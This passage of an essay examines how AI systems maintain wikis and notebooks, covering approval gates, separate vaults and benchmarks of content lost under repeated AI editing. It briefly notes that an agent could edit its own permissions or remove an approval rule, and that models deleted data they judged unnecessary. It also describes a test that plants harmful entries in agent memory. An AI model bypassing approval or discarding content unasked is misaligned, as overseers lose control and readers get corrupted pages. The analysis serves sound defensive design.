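The most practical reply is that human-written knowledge bases go stale, as the ATLAS wiki did, and banning AI writing would not get anyone to revise the old pages. Gohr might answer that an AI can find the stale pages and leave the rewriting to people. That would help a team with 40 old pages and someone assigned to fix them, but at ATLAS the list would be very long, and people already don't have time to rewrite the pages.

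Readers can at least tell from an old page's date that it may be outdated, but a page that an AI updated yesterday looks current even if the AI misread the source. Neglect is therefore less dangerous where readers check dates, though it still leaves them without the information they need.

Another reply is that nobody can reliably identify AI text. Critics of the German rule called it unenforceable for this reason. Wikipedia's guideline acknowledges that some people write like language models and requires more than stylistic evidence before sanctions. Lum notes that editors often point to em dashes as a sign of AI, although Wikipedia's own style uses them. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned users who paste text containing metadata from major chatbots, but text without that metadata doesn't trigger the warning.

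Under the guideline, reviewers in doubtful cases should consider whether the text follows the content policies, which they would have to do even without a ban. An editor who uses AI and checks every claim will probably go unnoticed. The ban makes more difference in obvious cases, such as an article that still contains a chatbot's offer to rewrite it, because reviewers can remove the text without first debating whether AI writing is acceptable. In a private knowledge base, the owner can deny the AI write access, although that won't stop an employee from pasting in a chatbot's answer.

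Wikipedia's reasons also apply only partly to company knowledge bases and private notebooks. Wikipedia bans original research, so a page that draws a new conclusion from several sources is unacceptable there even if the conclusion is correct. A company may want such a page, like the one on services at risk from the database change. In a private notebook, the person who saves time by using AI also suffers from its mistakes, so the social contract about cleaning up after oneself hardly applies.

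An employee who has an AI generate 40 pages for a company wiki saves an afternoon, but her colleagues have to work out which pages are wrong. The same imbalance overwhelmed Wikipedia's editors, but a company knows who the employee is and can require her to check the pages before anyone else sees them.

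## The case for AI drafts under human approval or in a separate area

If a company makes an employee check her 40 AI-written pages before anyone else sees them, it gets the drafts without leaving her colleagues to clean them up. Organisations and note-takers arrange this in two main ways. Under separation, AI pages and human notes are kept in different places, and only a person moves text between them. Under approval, the AI works on the pages that people already use, but a person must approve each change before it takes effect. Supporters of either arrangement think an AI drafts well enough to save time, but not well enough for its text to go straight into pages that people trust.

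### Ango's two vaults

Steph Ango runs Obsidian, the program in which Karpathy reads his wiki. According to VentureBeat's *Karpathy shares LLM knowledge base architecture that bypasses RAG*, Ango responded to Karpathy's design with advice on what he called "contamination mitigation". He advised users to keep their personal vault (Obsidian's word for a folder of notes) clean, let agents work in a second, messy vault, and bring over only the useful results.

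In an interview, Cortex's *The Philosophy of Obsidian, with CEO Steph Ango*, Ango says he brings little outside material into his vault and hardly uses AI in his notes. He worries that people who accept suggestions without understanding the reasons will build later decisions on a shaky foundation. He summarises his own journal every week or month, then summarises those summaries every six months and every year, though an AI could do this in seconds. For someone who works this way, keeping the vaults separate guarantees that the owner has at some point thought about everything in the clean one.

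Separation also keeps AI pages from crowding out a person's own notes. If Newton had kept a few hundred notes of his own in the same folder as his wiki, most of his search results would now be Claude's pages. And an AI without permission to write to the human vault can't damage anything in it, however badly it misreads a source.

Separation also makes human effort easier to control. Under approval, someone must decide on every change the AI proposes. Separation removes that obligation and lets most AI pages stay in the messy vault for good, so the owner's workload depends on how many pages she wants, not how many the AI produces.

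Moving a note out of a private area takes some work. *Three spaces of context*, by trm, describes the procedure for someone who thinks in a private vault and keeps a software project's documents in git. The writer edits the note for its new audience, removing private expressions, stale links and "maybe" language, then saves it with the project and leaves a pointer to it in the vault. She can keep changing the vault note, but the project's version is now the authoritative one. The procedure is meant for a person's rough notes, but it would suit AI drafts just as well, and editing a draft would make the person read it before moving it.

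### What separation costs

trm's rule about which version counts addresses a real danger. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a system that lets scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations. Its developers once maintained two copies of the agents' instructions by hand, and the copies diverged until one taught Docker and the other taught Apptainer, a rival program for packaging software. The developers now keep a single copy, and an automatic test fails if a second one appears. A page that someone copies out of a messy vault can drift in the same way. If the AI later corrects its version, the correction doesn't cross over unless a person notices it and carries it.

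Separation also breaks links. In a Hacker News discussion about splitting vaults by topic, sReinwald (2026) objected that doing so gives up one of Obsidian's strongest features for tidier folders. sReinwald would split off only material unconnected to anything else, such as notes on a Dungeons & Dragons campaign. An AI's research pages are rarely unconnected, because people usually ask for research related to their current work.

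dsebastien, in *Don't keep AI out of your vault*, rejects the choice between a vault without AI and a polluted one. The better option, on this view, is a vault whose owner designs the structure, with the structure deciding what the AI may touch. dsebastien has the same fear as Ango, that people will let AI replace their thinking until the vault becomes an "AI landfill", but wants to deal with it inside the vault. dsebastien, in *Obsidian Starter Kit v4 Is Live*, says the kit builds in provenance, confidence and a "graduation path" so that AI text can sit beside permanent notes. The kit is dsebastien's own product, and the announcement offers no evidence that the labels keep anything clean.

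Ango and dsebastien disagree less than it sounds, since both want to keep AI text recognisable. A label on each page preserves the links and allows one search over everything, but it works only if the software applies it correctly and readers notice it. A folder that the AI can't write to doesn't depend on either condition. In *Claude meets Obsidian*, engineeringagency suggests deciding by purpose, because an AI-written wiki suits a research project but a personal thinking tool depends on its owner's experience and input. That distinction seems right for individuals but helps less with a company's handbook, which isn't meant as a thinking tool.

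Ango himself lets AI text reach readers of Obsidian's help pages, which together are about as long as four novels. People maintain the English version. Whenever someone changes it, scripts use a model to update the translations into about 40 languages within five minutes, and volunteers correct them afterwards. He puts the accuracy at around 90%. Volunteers used to translate everything by hand into 12 to 15 languages, and many pages fell behind. After Obsidian made its commercial licence optional, outdated pages in about half of those languages could still lead readers to think they had to pay.

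The most prominent advocate of separate vaults publishes AI translations that nobody has reviewed, and with good reason, because the neglected human translations were also wrong. He keeps a different boundary by never letting the model rewrite the English pages, so a volunteer who doubts a translation can always compare it with text that a person takes responsibility for.

### One change through an approval gate

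The *memorywire* format is for agents' stored memories, which are short records rather than wiki pages, but it specifies an approval gate in unusual detail. Suppose the software company's agent stores the supplier's new date in this format.

1. The agent asks to remember that support for version 12 ends on 31 March. The request must contain the agent's identifier, the type of memory and the text. It can also include a source, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a flag that asks for approval.
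2. If the request carries the flag, or matches a rule that the operator has set, the software compares it with what is already in the database. It sends the reviewer the original request, the diff and, if the agent supplied any, its reasoning.
3. The new record enters the database with a marker in the field that normally holds a deletion time. Searches skip every record with an entry in that field, so no agent can draw on the new date yet.
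4. The reviewer approves, which clears the marker, or rejects, which deletes the record. She can also merge the record with an existing one or delete an older record that it replaces.
5. The log receives the decision, the reviewer's identity, the time and any reason she gives.

The extra options in the fourth step matter here because plain approval would add the March date without removing the June date, and the agent might later find either. The reviewer also has to notice the older record and remove it.

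A gate like this is only as strict as its settings. *memorywire* leaves approval off by default, so a request without the flag goes straight into the database unless one of the operator's rules catches it. An optional feature looks for patterns that the reviewer always approves and, after a set number of consistent decisions, allows such changes without asking. This is sensible if the reviewer reads each change, but 20 approvals clicked through without reading also count as 20 consistent decisions and can lead the software to stop asking. The approval log is also not fully reliable, because reviewers share a single access token and anyone who can write to the database file can alter the log.

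Nobody has yet tested the format's review screen with users. *memorywire* plans a study of 10 to 20 operators that will mainly measure how long they spend on each review. Review time doesn't show whether operators catch errors, which matters more for a knowledge base.

For pages in git, the usual approval step is a change request, which shows a diff and takes effect only when someone merges it. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026), an account of a software project in which its Codex agent wrote the code, describes a recurring agent that looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and opens change requests to fix it. This is close to the maintenance Karpathy wants, with an approval step added. However, OpenAI also says that people may review change requests but don't have to, and that it has moved most of the reviewing to other agents. A change request therefore allows human approval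 but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI's agent can also check documentation against running code, whereas an agent that maintains a refund policy can check it only against other text.

*Vault Operator*, a plugin for Obsidian, offers a similar gate for private notes, according to its developer. The owner must approve every change, except for kinds of change they have exempted. The plugin also saves a checkpoint for each task, so the owner can undo the whole task with one click. Note-takers can therefore get an approval gate without building one, but the developer gives no data on how often they reject a change or what they miss when reviewing.

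### The reach of a shared error

The harm from a mistake grows with the number of people who act on it, but reviewing a change takes about as long for a page with five readers as for one with 500. A check that would waste time in a private notebook can therefore be worthwhile on a shared page. A wrong date in Newton's wiki misleads Newton, who checks the source before he publishes, while a wrong date on the software company's database page misleads every engineer who opens it.

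An error in a knowledge base spreads further when other AIs read it. VentureBeat describes a design by the founder of Secondmate, a company that makes software for building agents, in which ten agents share one wiki and start each session with a briefing from it. A single unchecked hallucination could "infect" the memory of all ten, so a separate model scores every draft before it enters the live wiki. An AI reviewer is faster than a person but may miss some of the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft, and VentureBeat reports no test of how many errors the scoring stops.

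PegasusAI Studio, the scientists' system, has the same risk. Thareja and colleagues convert one knowledge base into instructions for five coding agents, so a correction reaches all of them at the next update, and so would a mistake. Studio uses a fixed version of the knowledge base, and administrators decide when to move to a newer version or go back to an older one. They can in effect approve a batch of changes at once, which takes less time than approving each edit but means each edit gets less attention.

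Plexl AI's *Vault best practices* (2026), a vendor's guide for investment firms, sets a probation period for agents and automated routines because a broken routine at the shared level affects every agent that refers to it. New agents and routines start in a personal or project area. They can move to the shared level once their configuration has gone unchanged for two weeks and two people have confirmed that their output is correct. The guide says these rules reflect more than 20 installations but gives no error rates from before or after the rules were introduced.

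A shared error would matter less if people could easily remove it later. *memorywire* includes an experiment on this, using a benchmark by the same author called PurgeBench. The benchmark plants 30 harmful entries in an agent's memory, runs a clean-up method and computes a score:

score = 2EU/(E + U) × R

E measures how completely the method removes the harmful entries, U measures how much of the useful memory survives, and R measures how well the store keeps the harmful entries from returning. Doing nothing scores 0 because E is 0, as does deleting everything, because U is 0. The best of seven methods deleted whatever came from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. A method that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. When a harmful instruction sat inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source, no automatic method could remove it without destroying the true part.

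An ordinary AI mistake in a wiki resembles that last case. It is typically one wrong sentence on a mostly correct page, written by an AI that everyone has agreed to trust, so deleting by source won't find it. The comparison is imperfect, because PurgeBench tests planted attacks and its author was evaluating his own tool, but it favours catching errors before publication over cleaning up afterwards.

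Delays also affect every reader, which weakens the argument from reach. While the March date awaits approval, all the engineers still read that support lasts until June. If the reviewer is on holiday for three weeks, the approval step does the same damage as an AI that misread the notice. Grokipedia's frozen queue shows how large a backlog can grow when nobody is obliged to clear it. The argument therefore supports fast review of important changes, but not an approval step with no reviewer available. A notice on the page that a change is pending would at least send readers to the source.

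### Approval for some changes only

A team can keep the review queue short by asking a person only about changes that could do serious harm. In *From Scattered to Structured*, Keim and Kaplan (2026) propose this for knowledge about the architecture of a large software system, which is usually scattered across code, diagrams, requirements and meeting notes. An agent would compare these sources whenever one changes. It would resolve minor inconsistencies itself and take critical conflicts to a software architect, with a specific question and some possible answers. It would also need confirmation before removing outdated information or merging conflicting decisions.

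Removals and merges deserve the extra caution because readers can see and challenge a wrong addition, but they won't see text that is gone from the page. Keim and Kaplan point out that an obsolete design decision may still explain why the system looks as it does. Git would keep the old text, but only someone who suspects it existed will search for it.

Sorting conflicts by severity is harder because the agent has to do the sorting. Keim and Kaplan note that an apparent contradiction between two documents may be the agent's misreading of one of them, or it may be intentional because the team has agreed on a change but not yet built it. An agent that classed such an intentional conflict as minor could "correct" the plan to match the old code without asking anyone. The proposal is a research plan, so there are no results yet on how often this would happen.

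Thareja and colleagues draw the line by place and type of action instead. They describe three settings. At "assist", the agent answers questions and suggests changes that the user makes. At "approve", the agent makes changes itself but asks before the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it never asks. The standard setting is "approve", and in practice it works like this:

| Action | Does the agent ask first? |
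|---|---|
| Reading files, logs and documentation | No |
| Editing the user's own project and data folders | No |
| Writing anywhere else in the user's files | Always |
| Starting a computation | Always, even if the user has turned off other confirmations |

Software can enforce these rules without judging what a change means, so a model that underestimates the importance of an edit still can't bypass them. The third rule exists partly because the agent's settings lie outside the project folders, and an agent that could edit them might change its own permissions. Studio's approvals cover files and computations, not pages of a knowledge base, but the same reasoning applies to Karpathy's rules file, because an AI that can edit the file without asking can remove the rule requiring it to ask.

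A page's folder is only a rough guide to how much an edit matters, though. Changing one digit of a refund limit in an ordinary folder is a small edit, but it may do more harm than deleting ten old pages. A folder rule would catch it only if someone had already put the refund page in a protected folder. Keim and Kaplan's agent might recognise the change as critical wherever it occurred. The two methods can work together. Fixed rules can cover deletions, merges, the rules file and pages known to be sensitive, and the model can use its judgement to raise further questions for people, but not to exempt a change from a fixed rule.

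### Widening the rights of a proven writer

Thareja and colleagues have not put any type of action on autopilot because they first want evidence that agents can perform it without human correction. Studio therefore records whether a user asked the assistant after a failed computation, whether she ran the work again and how the new run ended. It then asks her whether the suggestion fixed the problem. The team had not yet collected any of these answers for evaluation.

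Customer support organisations have granted rights to human staff on this principle for decades. In Knowledge-Centered Service, a method from the Consortium for Service Innovation, support staff write and correct help articles while they answer customers. A new writer, called a candidate, can draft articles but needs someone else to review them. Coaches check samples of her work against a checklist. When it is consistently good, she becomes a contributor, who can finish articles for internal use without prior review. She may later become a publisher, who can release articles to customers. The organisation can take these rights away if her work gets worse.

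This solves the queue problem, since reviewers spend their time on beginners and on samples instead of on everything. It is hard to apply to an AI because it relies on the licence being used by the same candidate who earned it, and an AI assistant can keep its name while the model underneath changes every few months. Newton's wiki has already had two models write for it. At Studio, every agent sends its requests to one "virtual" model name, and the system passes each request to whichever of several open models has capacity, with a commercial model in reserve, so two consecutive answers from the same assistant may come from different models.

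A good record also takes time to build. If reviewers check n similar changes, miss nothing and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is nearly 10% after 30 changes and about 1% after 300. A wiki that receives ten AI changes a week would need 30 weeks to reach 300, and the company may well have switched to another model by then.

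It is easier to test an AI than a person before giving it permission to edit. A company can save 300 past changes, with their sources and the reviewers' decisions, and run them all through a new model on the day it becomes available. Redoing that many articles would take a new employee too long. Scripts can compare dates, amounts and deletions with the earlier decisions, but someone still has to judge the results. Corrections can also carry over to a new model if people write them into the rules file, though they need retesting because the new model may follow the same rule differently.

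The method could therefore work for an AI if the licence applied to a specific combination of model, rules file and tools, and lapsed when any of them changed. Plexl AI's two weeks without a configuration change are a rough version of this, but they measure time rather than how many changes anyone has checked. Studio records which model it used, so it could keep a separate history for each model.

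Even then, an AI's reliability in updating dates is little evidence that it can merge pages safely. Each type of change needs its own track record, which takes longest to build for destructive changes. A team that merges pages twice a month would have 24 examples after a year, too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. A person will probably need to approve those changes through many generations of models.

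## Whether content survives repeated editing by AI

An AI can damage a page in one step by merging it badly with another, but a page can also deteriorate through a series of edits that each seemed acceptable. A page on a busy subject may go through dozens of AI edits in a year. Each time, the model has to change what the new source affects and leave the rest alone. If it garbles a sentence, the next edit starts from the garbled version.

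Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), three researchers at Microsoft, measured how much of a document's content survives repeated editing by AI. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, they used their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, to have 19 models edit documents from 52 fields of work 20 times in a row.

### Edits that should cancel out

To score an edit, researchers usually need someone to write out the correct result first. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one task, a model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, the model merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error from one of the two steps.

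The benchmark has 310 sets of files. Each set contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words), five to ten pairs of edits, and some related documents that the model doesn't need. Ten consecutive pairs make 20 interactions, and some pairs are repeated if a set has fewer than ten. Each interaction is a separate session, so the model sees only the files that the previous session produced.

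A program then breaks the final document into its parts and compares them with those of the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. The score falls if 200 g of butter has become 800 g, but not if the model has written it as 0.2 kg. Each of the 52 fields has its own program.

A model could earn a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had an AI judge classify 12,409 steps, and it found that the models had attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of them. In about one step in six, the model had done only part of what the instruction required. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

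### Why a loss of 1% per edit is misleading

All 19 models lost content over 20 interactions. They lost an average of 50%, and the three best lost an average of 25%. The table shows those three and GPT 4o, an older model.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more | Share of total loss from such drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
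| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

If each edit preserves a share r of the content, 20 edits preserve r²⁰. For Gemini, r²⁰ = 0.809, so r is about 0.9895 and the average loss is about 1.05% per edit. The same calculation gives about 1.6% for Claude and 1.7% for GPT 5.4. Over 20 edits, Gemini loses about 19% of the content, even though a 1% loss per edit may seem tolerable for a wiki.

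The losses were much more uneven than that. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a score drop of at least ten points in one round trip, meaning an edit and its reversal. Gemini lost 19.1 points on average, about 16.5 from critical failures and 2.6 from smaller errors. Only 38.1% of its runs had a critical failure, so those runs lost an average of roughly 43 points that way. Most of Gemini's documents therefore stayed nearly intact, while a large minority were badly damaged.

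This makes a short trial unreliable. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so a company that tries the model on five pages will probably see nothing wrong. Early scores also predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after 20 they scored 48.3% and 64.1%.

When weaker models damage a page, they mostly delete content, while the best models mostly keep the content but introduce errors into it. These errors are harder to spot, because a page with a wrong refund limit looks the same as before, while a page that has lost a third of its text is visibly shorter.

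Another AI may not spot the damage either. The researchers had GPT 5.4 judge how closely edited documents matched the originals. Among documents similar in length to the original, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the real scores. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents looked so much like the originals. This is a concern for designs like the Error Book, which relies on a model to find unsupported facts, although checking one claim against its source may be easier than comparing two whole documents.

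### Long documents, irrelevant files and tools

GPT 5.4 scored lower on longer documents, and the gap widened with more interactions. After two interactions, it scored 97.3% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1% on documents of 10,000. After 20, it scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens, 79.0% on documents of 4,000 and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Ten thousand tokens is about 7,500 words, so Newton's 12,000-word page on Meta is longer than any document in this test.

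The irrelevant files also lowered scores. Without them, GPT 5.4 scored only 0.4 points higher after two interactions but 6.3 points higher after 20. An AI maintaining a knowledge base often reads irrelevant text, because it must open several pages to find which ones a new source affects. Further editing also lowered scores, though the decline slowed. After 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored below 60% and was still losing content.

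Subject matter made the biggest difference. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of the content, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work. Gemini reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did worse with prose, which makes up most wiki pages, than with code and highly structured records.

In the main test, the models had no tools and wrote out every changed file in full. When the researchers gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, all four did worse, by an average of six points. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. A model with tools can change one line and leave the rest of the file untouched, but the models often still wrote out whole files. They also had to process two to five times as much text as they did without tools.

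In the Hacker News discussion of the paper, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, simonw objected that reading and writing entire files is "just round-tripping with an extra step". A good editing tool would have commands for replacing or inserting a particular passage. The models could have made such replacements by running Python, and the better ones did use code more often, in 45% of cases for GPT 5.4 and 10% for GPT 4.1. The objection is still fair, because the experiment shows only that one simple set of tools didn't help, and the researchers say it was not an optimised system.

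### How editing a wiki differs

Microsoft followed the paper with a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for work with little human checking between steps. The scores measure how well content survives, not whether a model completed its tasks or would have satisfied users. The note adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figures for how much these measures help.

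The benchmark differs from wiki maintenance mainly in leaving out edits that only add text. A model could reverse those by deleting what it had just added, so they would test very little. But a large part of an AI's work in maintaining a wiki is adding paragraphs, links or log entries, which it can do without changing the existing text.

An AI that maintains a knowledge base can also check its pages against their sources. In the benchmark, once a model has changed 200 g of butter to 800 g, no later session can recover the right amount. But an AI that has garbled the date on the software company's database page can reopen the supplier's notice and correct the page, if something prompts it to look.

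Other differences point the opposite way. The benchmark can only include reversible edits, which excludes ordinary maintenance such as shortening a page or improving its style. Those edits also give a model more freedom to change things than an instruction to sort a ledger by category does. A long-lived wiki will contain longer pages than the test documents, and some of its pages will go through far more than 20 edits.

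The 80.9% is therefore a poor forecast for a wiki page after 20 updates. It is a better guide to what happens when a model repeatedly writes out a whole document, which only some wiki operations require.

### Newer models and one-way edits

Newer models have replaced the three that led DELEGATE-52, and scores were rising quickly. The version of GPT 4o in the test scored 14.7%, while GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Two later benchmarks test newer models on ordinary edits without reversing them, but they use single tasks rather than a long series of edits to one document.

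Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, the last with a model labelled gpt-6-sol. Their benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours when it should be 20,075,477. The AI has to correct the workbook, the chart in the accompanying slides and the conclusions that depend on the figure, without changing the raw records or the data for other months and states. A product passes a task only if it makes every required change and preserves everything it should.

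| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (local edits in one file) | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium (edits that depend on context, some in linked files) | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard (related changes across three files) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The zeros make the products look worse than they are, because one failed check fails the whole task. On the hard tasks, Codex averaged about 80 out of 100 for preserving content and 44 for making the required changes. Some checks compare exact wording and may reject harmless alternatives. Wu and Wu also had no independent human ratings of the results. Even so, no product made all the required changes in any hard task. Codex delivered valid files for 49 hard tasks, and in all 49 it failed at least one check on text it should have left alone.

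The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. WorkBuddy changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as instructed, but dropped the requirement that the invoice be compliant. In another task, it changed a rule so that flights at least 15 minutes late counted as delayed, but the summary still listed a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time. Codex made all 50 easy edits correctly, but it also unhid a worksheet in eight spreadsheets.

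The dropped condition is the more worrying mistake for a wiki. A reader who notices that the rule and the flight summary disagree can investigate, but nothing in the new deadline suggests that a condition is missing. If the AI later condenses the page, it will have no reason to restore the condition.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline as tasks became more connected. Its 210 tasks range from one edit in one file to work that combines several documents. Programs checked the results, and their verdicts matched a human inspector's in 122 of 128 sampled cases. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex with written guidance for each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks. Averaged over all its software setups, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single edits but only 23.7% of the tasks that involved several documents. Processing a supplier's notice that affects a dozen wiki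 pages is closer to the multi-document tasks.

GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks when it could use only a fixed set of document commands, and 64.8% in Codex without the written guidance. This difference between setups supports simonw's suspicion that results for one set of tools may not predict results for another well, and Microsoft's claim that better software around a model can prevent some of the damage. A company should therefore test the model and the editing tools together.

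Jiang and colleagues describe "destructive editing", in which an agent gets the visible result right but breaks a formula or turns a proper table into loose text. A plain-text wiki page in Karpathy's format has no spreadsheet formulas to break, but a careless edit can remove links, citations or conditions and still leave a page that reads well.

### What rewriting does to meaning

A rewrite can also keep every fact and still mislead by making a tentative claim sound settled. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that named chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase named the disease as the cause.

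To find out how common this is, they had five models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. A sixth model, gpt-5.4-mini, compared each rewrite with the original and judged which expressed more certainty. When the models simply paraphrased a scientific finding, they changed its level of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it.

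The style of the rewrite mattered too. When asked to report a finding as if for *The New York Times*, two of the models changed the certainty of about 75% of the sentences. They often dropped qualifications or used stronger verbs such as "discovered". Newton gave a similar instruction when he had a model rewrite much of his wiki to sound like a news agency, though his model was more capable.

Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical sentences. A small Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

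These were mostly small, cheap models working on single sentences without context, so a leading model editing a whole page might do better. Judging certainty is also subjective. The 129 people who checked a sample agreed only weakly, although gpt-5.4-mini matched their average view better than a typical individual did. Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that people also exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings when reporting them in the media. But an AI can rewrite a thousand pages overnight, and cheap models are the obvious choice for that job.

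Researchers have also followed whole texts through longer chains, in which each step works from the previous step's output. Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used repeated translation and measured how facts and meaning drifted. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) extended the chain to 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text and passed on "the important parts" to the next copy.

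One of their texts was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt, and ran the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 details (34%) reached the end. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled into a stable, shorter version. The people, the place and the cost tended to survive. The quotations, attributions and qualifications disappeared early, so a reader of the final version would learn little about who doubted the plan or why.

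Some of this loss comes from the instruction, since a model told to pass on only the important parts is supposed to leave things out. The result is therefore more relevant to repeated summarising, such as when an AI condenses a page and then condenses it again each time it grows too long, than to correcting one date on a page, where the AI should leave nothing out.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also looked at how certainty changed over 100 steps. Texts with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence, so very confident texts became more cautious, whereas Belem and colleagues found mostly increases in certainty. Both results suggest that a tentative note in a knowledge base could end up sounding surer than the evidence allows.

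They then gave people either the original texts or the versions from the end of the chain. Readers rated the later versions as more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them and were less aware that the subject had several sides. So readers can't be relied on to complain when a page has deteriorated in this way, and may well think it has improved.

### Patches and whole-page rewrites

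An AI maintaining a knowledge base can patch a page or rewrite the whole page. To patch it, the AI specifies a passage and its replacement, and software leaves the rest unchanged. To rewrite it, the AI has to reproduce every sentence that should stay.

*What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) compared patches with full rewrites in computer code. It used ShinkaEvolve, a system in which a model proposes improved versions of a program, and counted how often a proposal lost a table already in the program. Depending on how the table identified its entries, patches lost it in 0.7% or 6.7% of cases, and full rewrites lost it in 45.8% or 78.9%.

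Much of this loss was deliberate. Models that deleted the table often said they did so because it was hard-coded, and many proposed that the program find the information itself. When a model rewrites text, it can therefore discard whatever it considers unnecessary, such as an obsolete design decision on a wiki page, as well as make copying mistakes.

Labelling the table made the models less likely to lose it. In one set of rewrites, they lost it 41.8% of the time when the comment beside it was about something unrelated, 16.1% with an instruction to keep it, and 18.2% or 20.1% with comments recording where it came from. If this holds for prose, a short provenance note beside an important statement would help protect it from the next rewrite, as well as helping readers check it. The note wouldn't be enough on its own, since the models still lost about one labelled table in five.

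The evidence on prose is thinner. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that lets an AI change only a limited part of a research manuscript, and keeps the change only if the document still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. Readers compared 16 pairs of drafts in which the facts were supposed to stay the same. They preferred the patched draft every time, although both drafts had fixed the original defect. But the manuscripts were short. The patches were also known to be good, so a model writing its own patches may do worse.

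Patches can leave the rest of a document out of date, as in WorkBuddy's summary, which described a late flight as punctual. *LEDGER* (2026) addresses this problem by tracking which sections of a document depend on each other. When a figure's caption changes, for example, the system finds every paragraph that refers to the figure. An AI can then make several small patches instead of one large rewrite. In a wiki, the links between pages provide a rough record of these dependencies, as long as someone or something keeps them accurate.

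Software can enforce the difference between a patch and a whole-page rewrite, so the owner can set separate approval rules for each. The owner can give the AI commands for replacing and inserting passages but none for overwriting an existing page, or use a script to reject any change outside the passage the AI said it would edit. Patches that add a sourced statement or correct a date could then take effect at once and be read by a person later, while a whole-page rewrite would wait for approval. A small patch can still introduce an error, such as a wrong refund limit, but the error is confined to a few words that are easy to see in a diff, at least until other pages draw on it.

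When a page does need rewriting, the AI should work from the original sources as well as the current page. If it works only from the page, it keeps the distortions from earlier edits, as the models did in DELEGATE-52. It still needs the page because people may have added things that no source contains.

### Page length, merges and splits

GPT 5.4 did much better on short documents when it had to write them out in full, which favours keeping pages short. Length should matter less if the AI only patches pages, since it doesn't have to reproduce the text around each change. But it still has to find every passage that the change affects, which is easier on a page of 800 words than on one of 8,000.

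Splitting an overgrown page is itself risky. Laban and colleagues labelled each task by the operations it involved and found that restructuring a whole document, for instance by splitting, merging or classifying its contents, was significantly harder than making local changes to the text. The comparison used only one model, GPT 5.2, and single round trips, but the result makes sense because a model splitting a page has to decide where every statement belongs and reproduce it there, which is much more than it has to do to correct a date.

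Keeping pages short from the start is safer. The rules file can set a maximum length, beyond which the AI puts new material on a new page and leaves the existing text where it is. But with more pages, one new fact affects more files, and the products in both office benchmarks did worst when changes had to agree across files. One page per database is probably a reasonable compromise, because with a page for each property of each database, every update would require searching for the affected pages.

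Splits, like merges, should need a person's approval, and the old pages should stay available until someone has accepted the new ones. A script can list every number, date, name, link and quotation that appears on the old pages but not on the new ones, and flag missing words such as "may" and "according to". These checks would catch many of the losses that Ghafouri and Ferrara observed, and a refund limit that had changed from 200 to 800. They could easily miss the loss of the invoice condition, because it contained no number or name and the sentence still read well without it. A person would have to compare the old text with the new to catch that.

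## Whether an AI should write new pages from its own earlier output

If an AI drops an invoice condition when it rewrites a page, a person can catch the mistake by comparing the new page with the old one. When an AI writes a new page from its own earlier answers, there is no old version to compare it with, and often no single source to check it against. People who favour such pages argue that if an answer was worth working out, it is worth keeping. But if the answer is wrong, the AI may later treat its own mistake as an established fact.

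### What write-back costs

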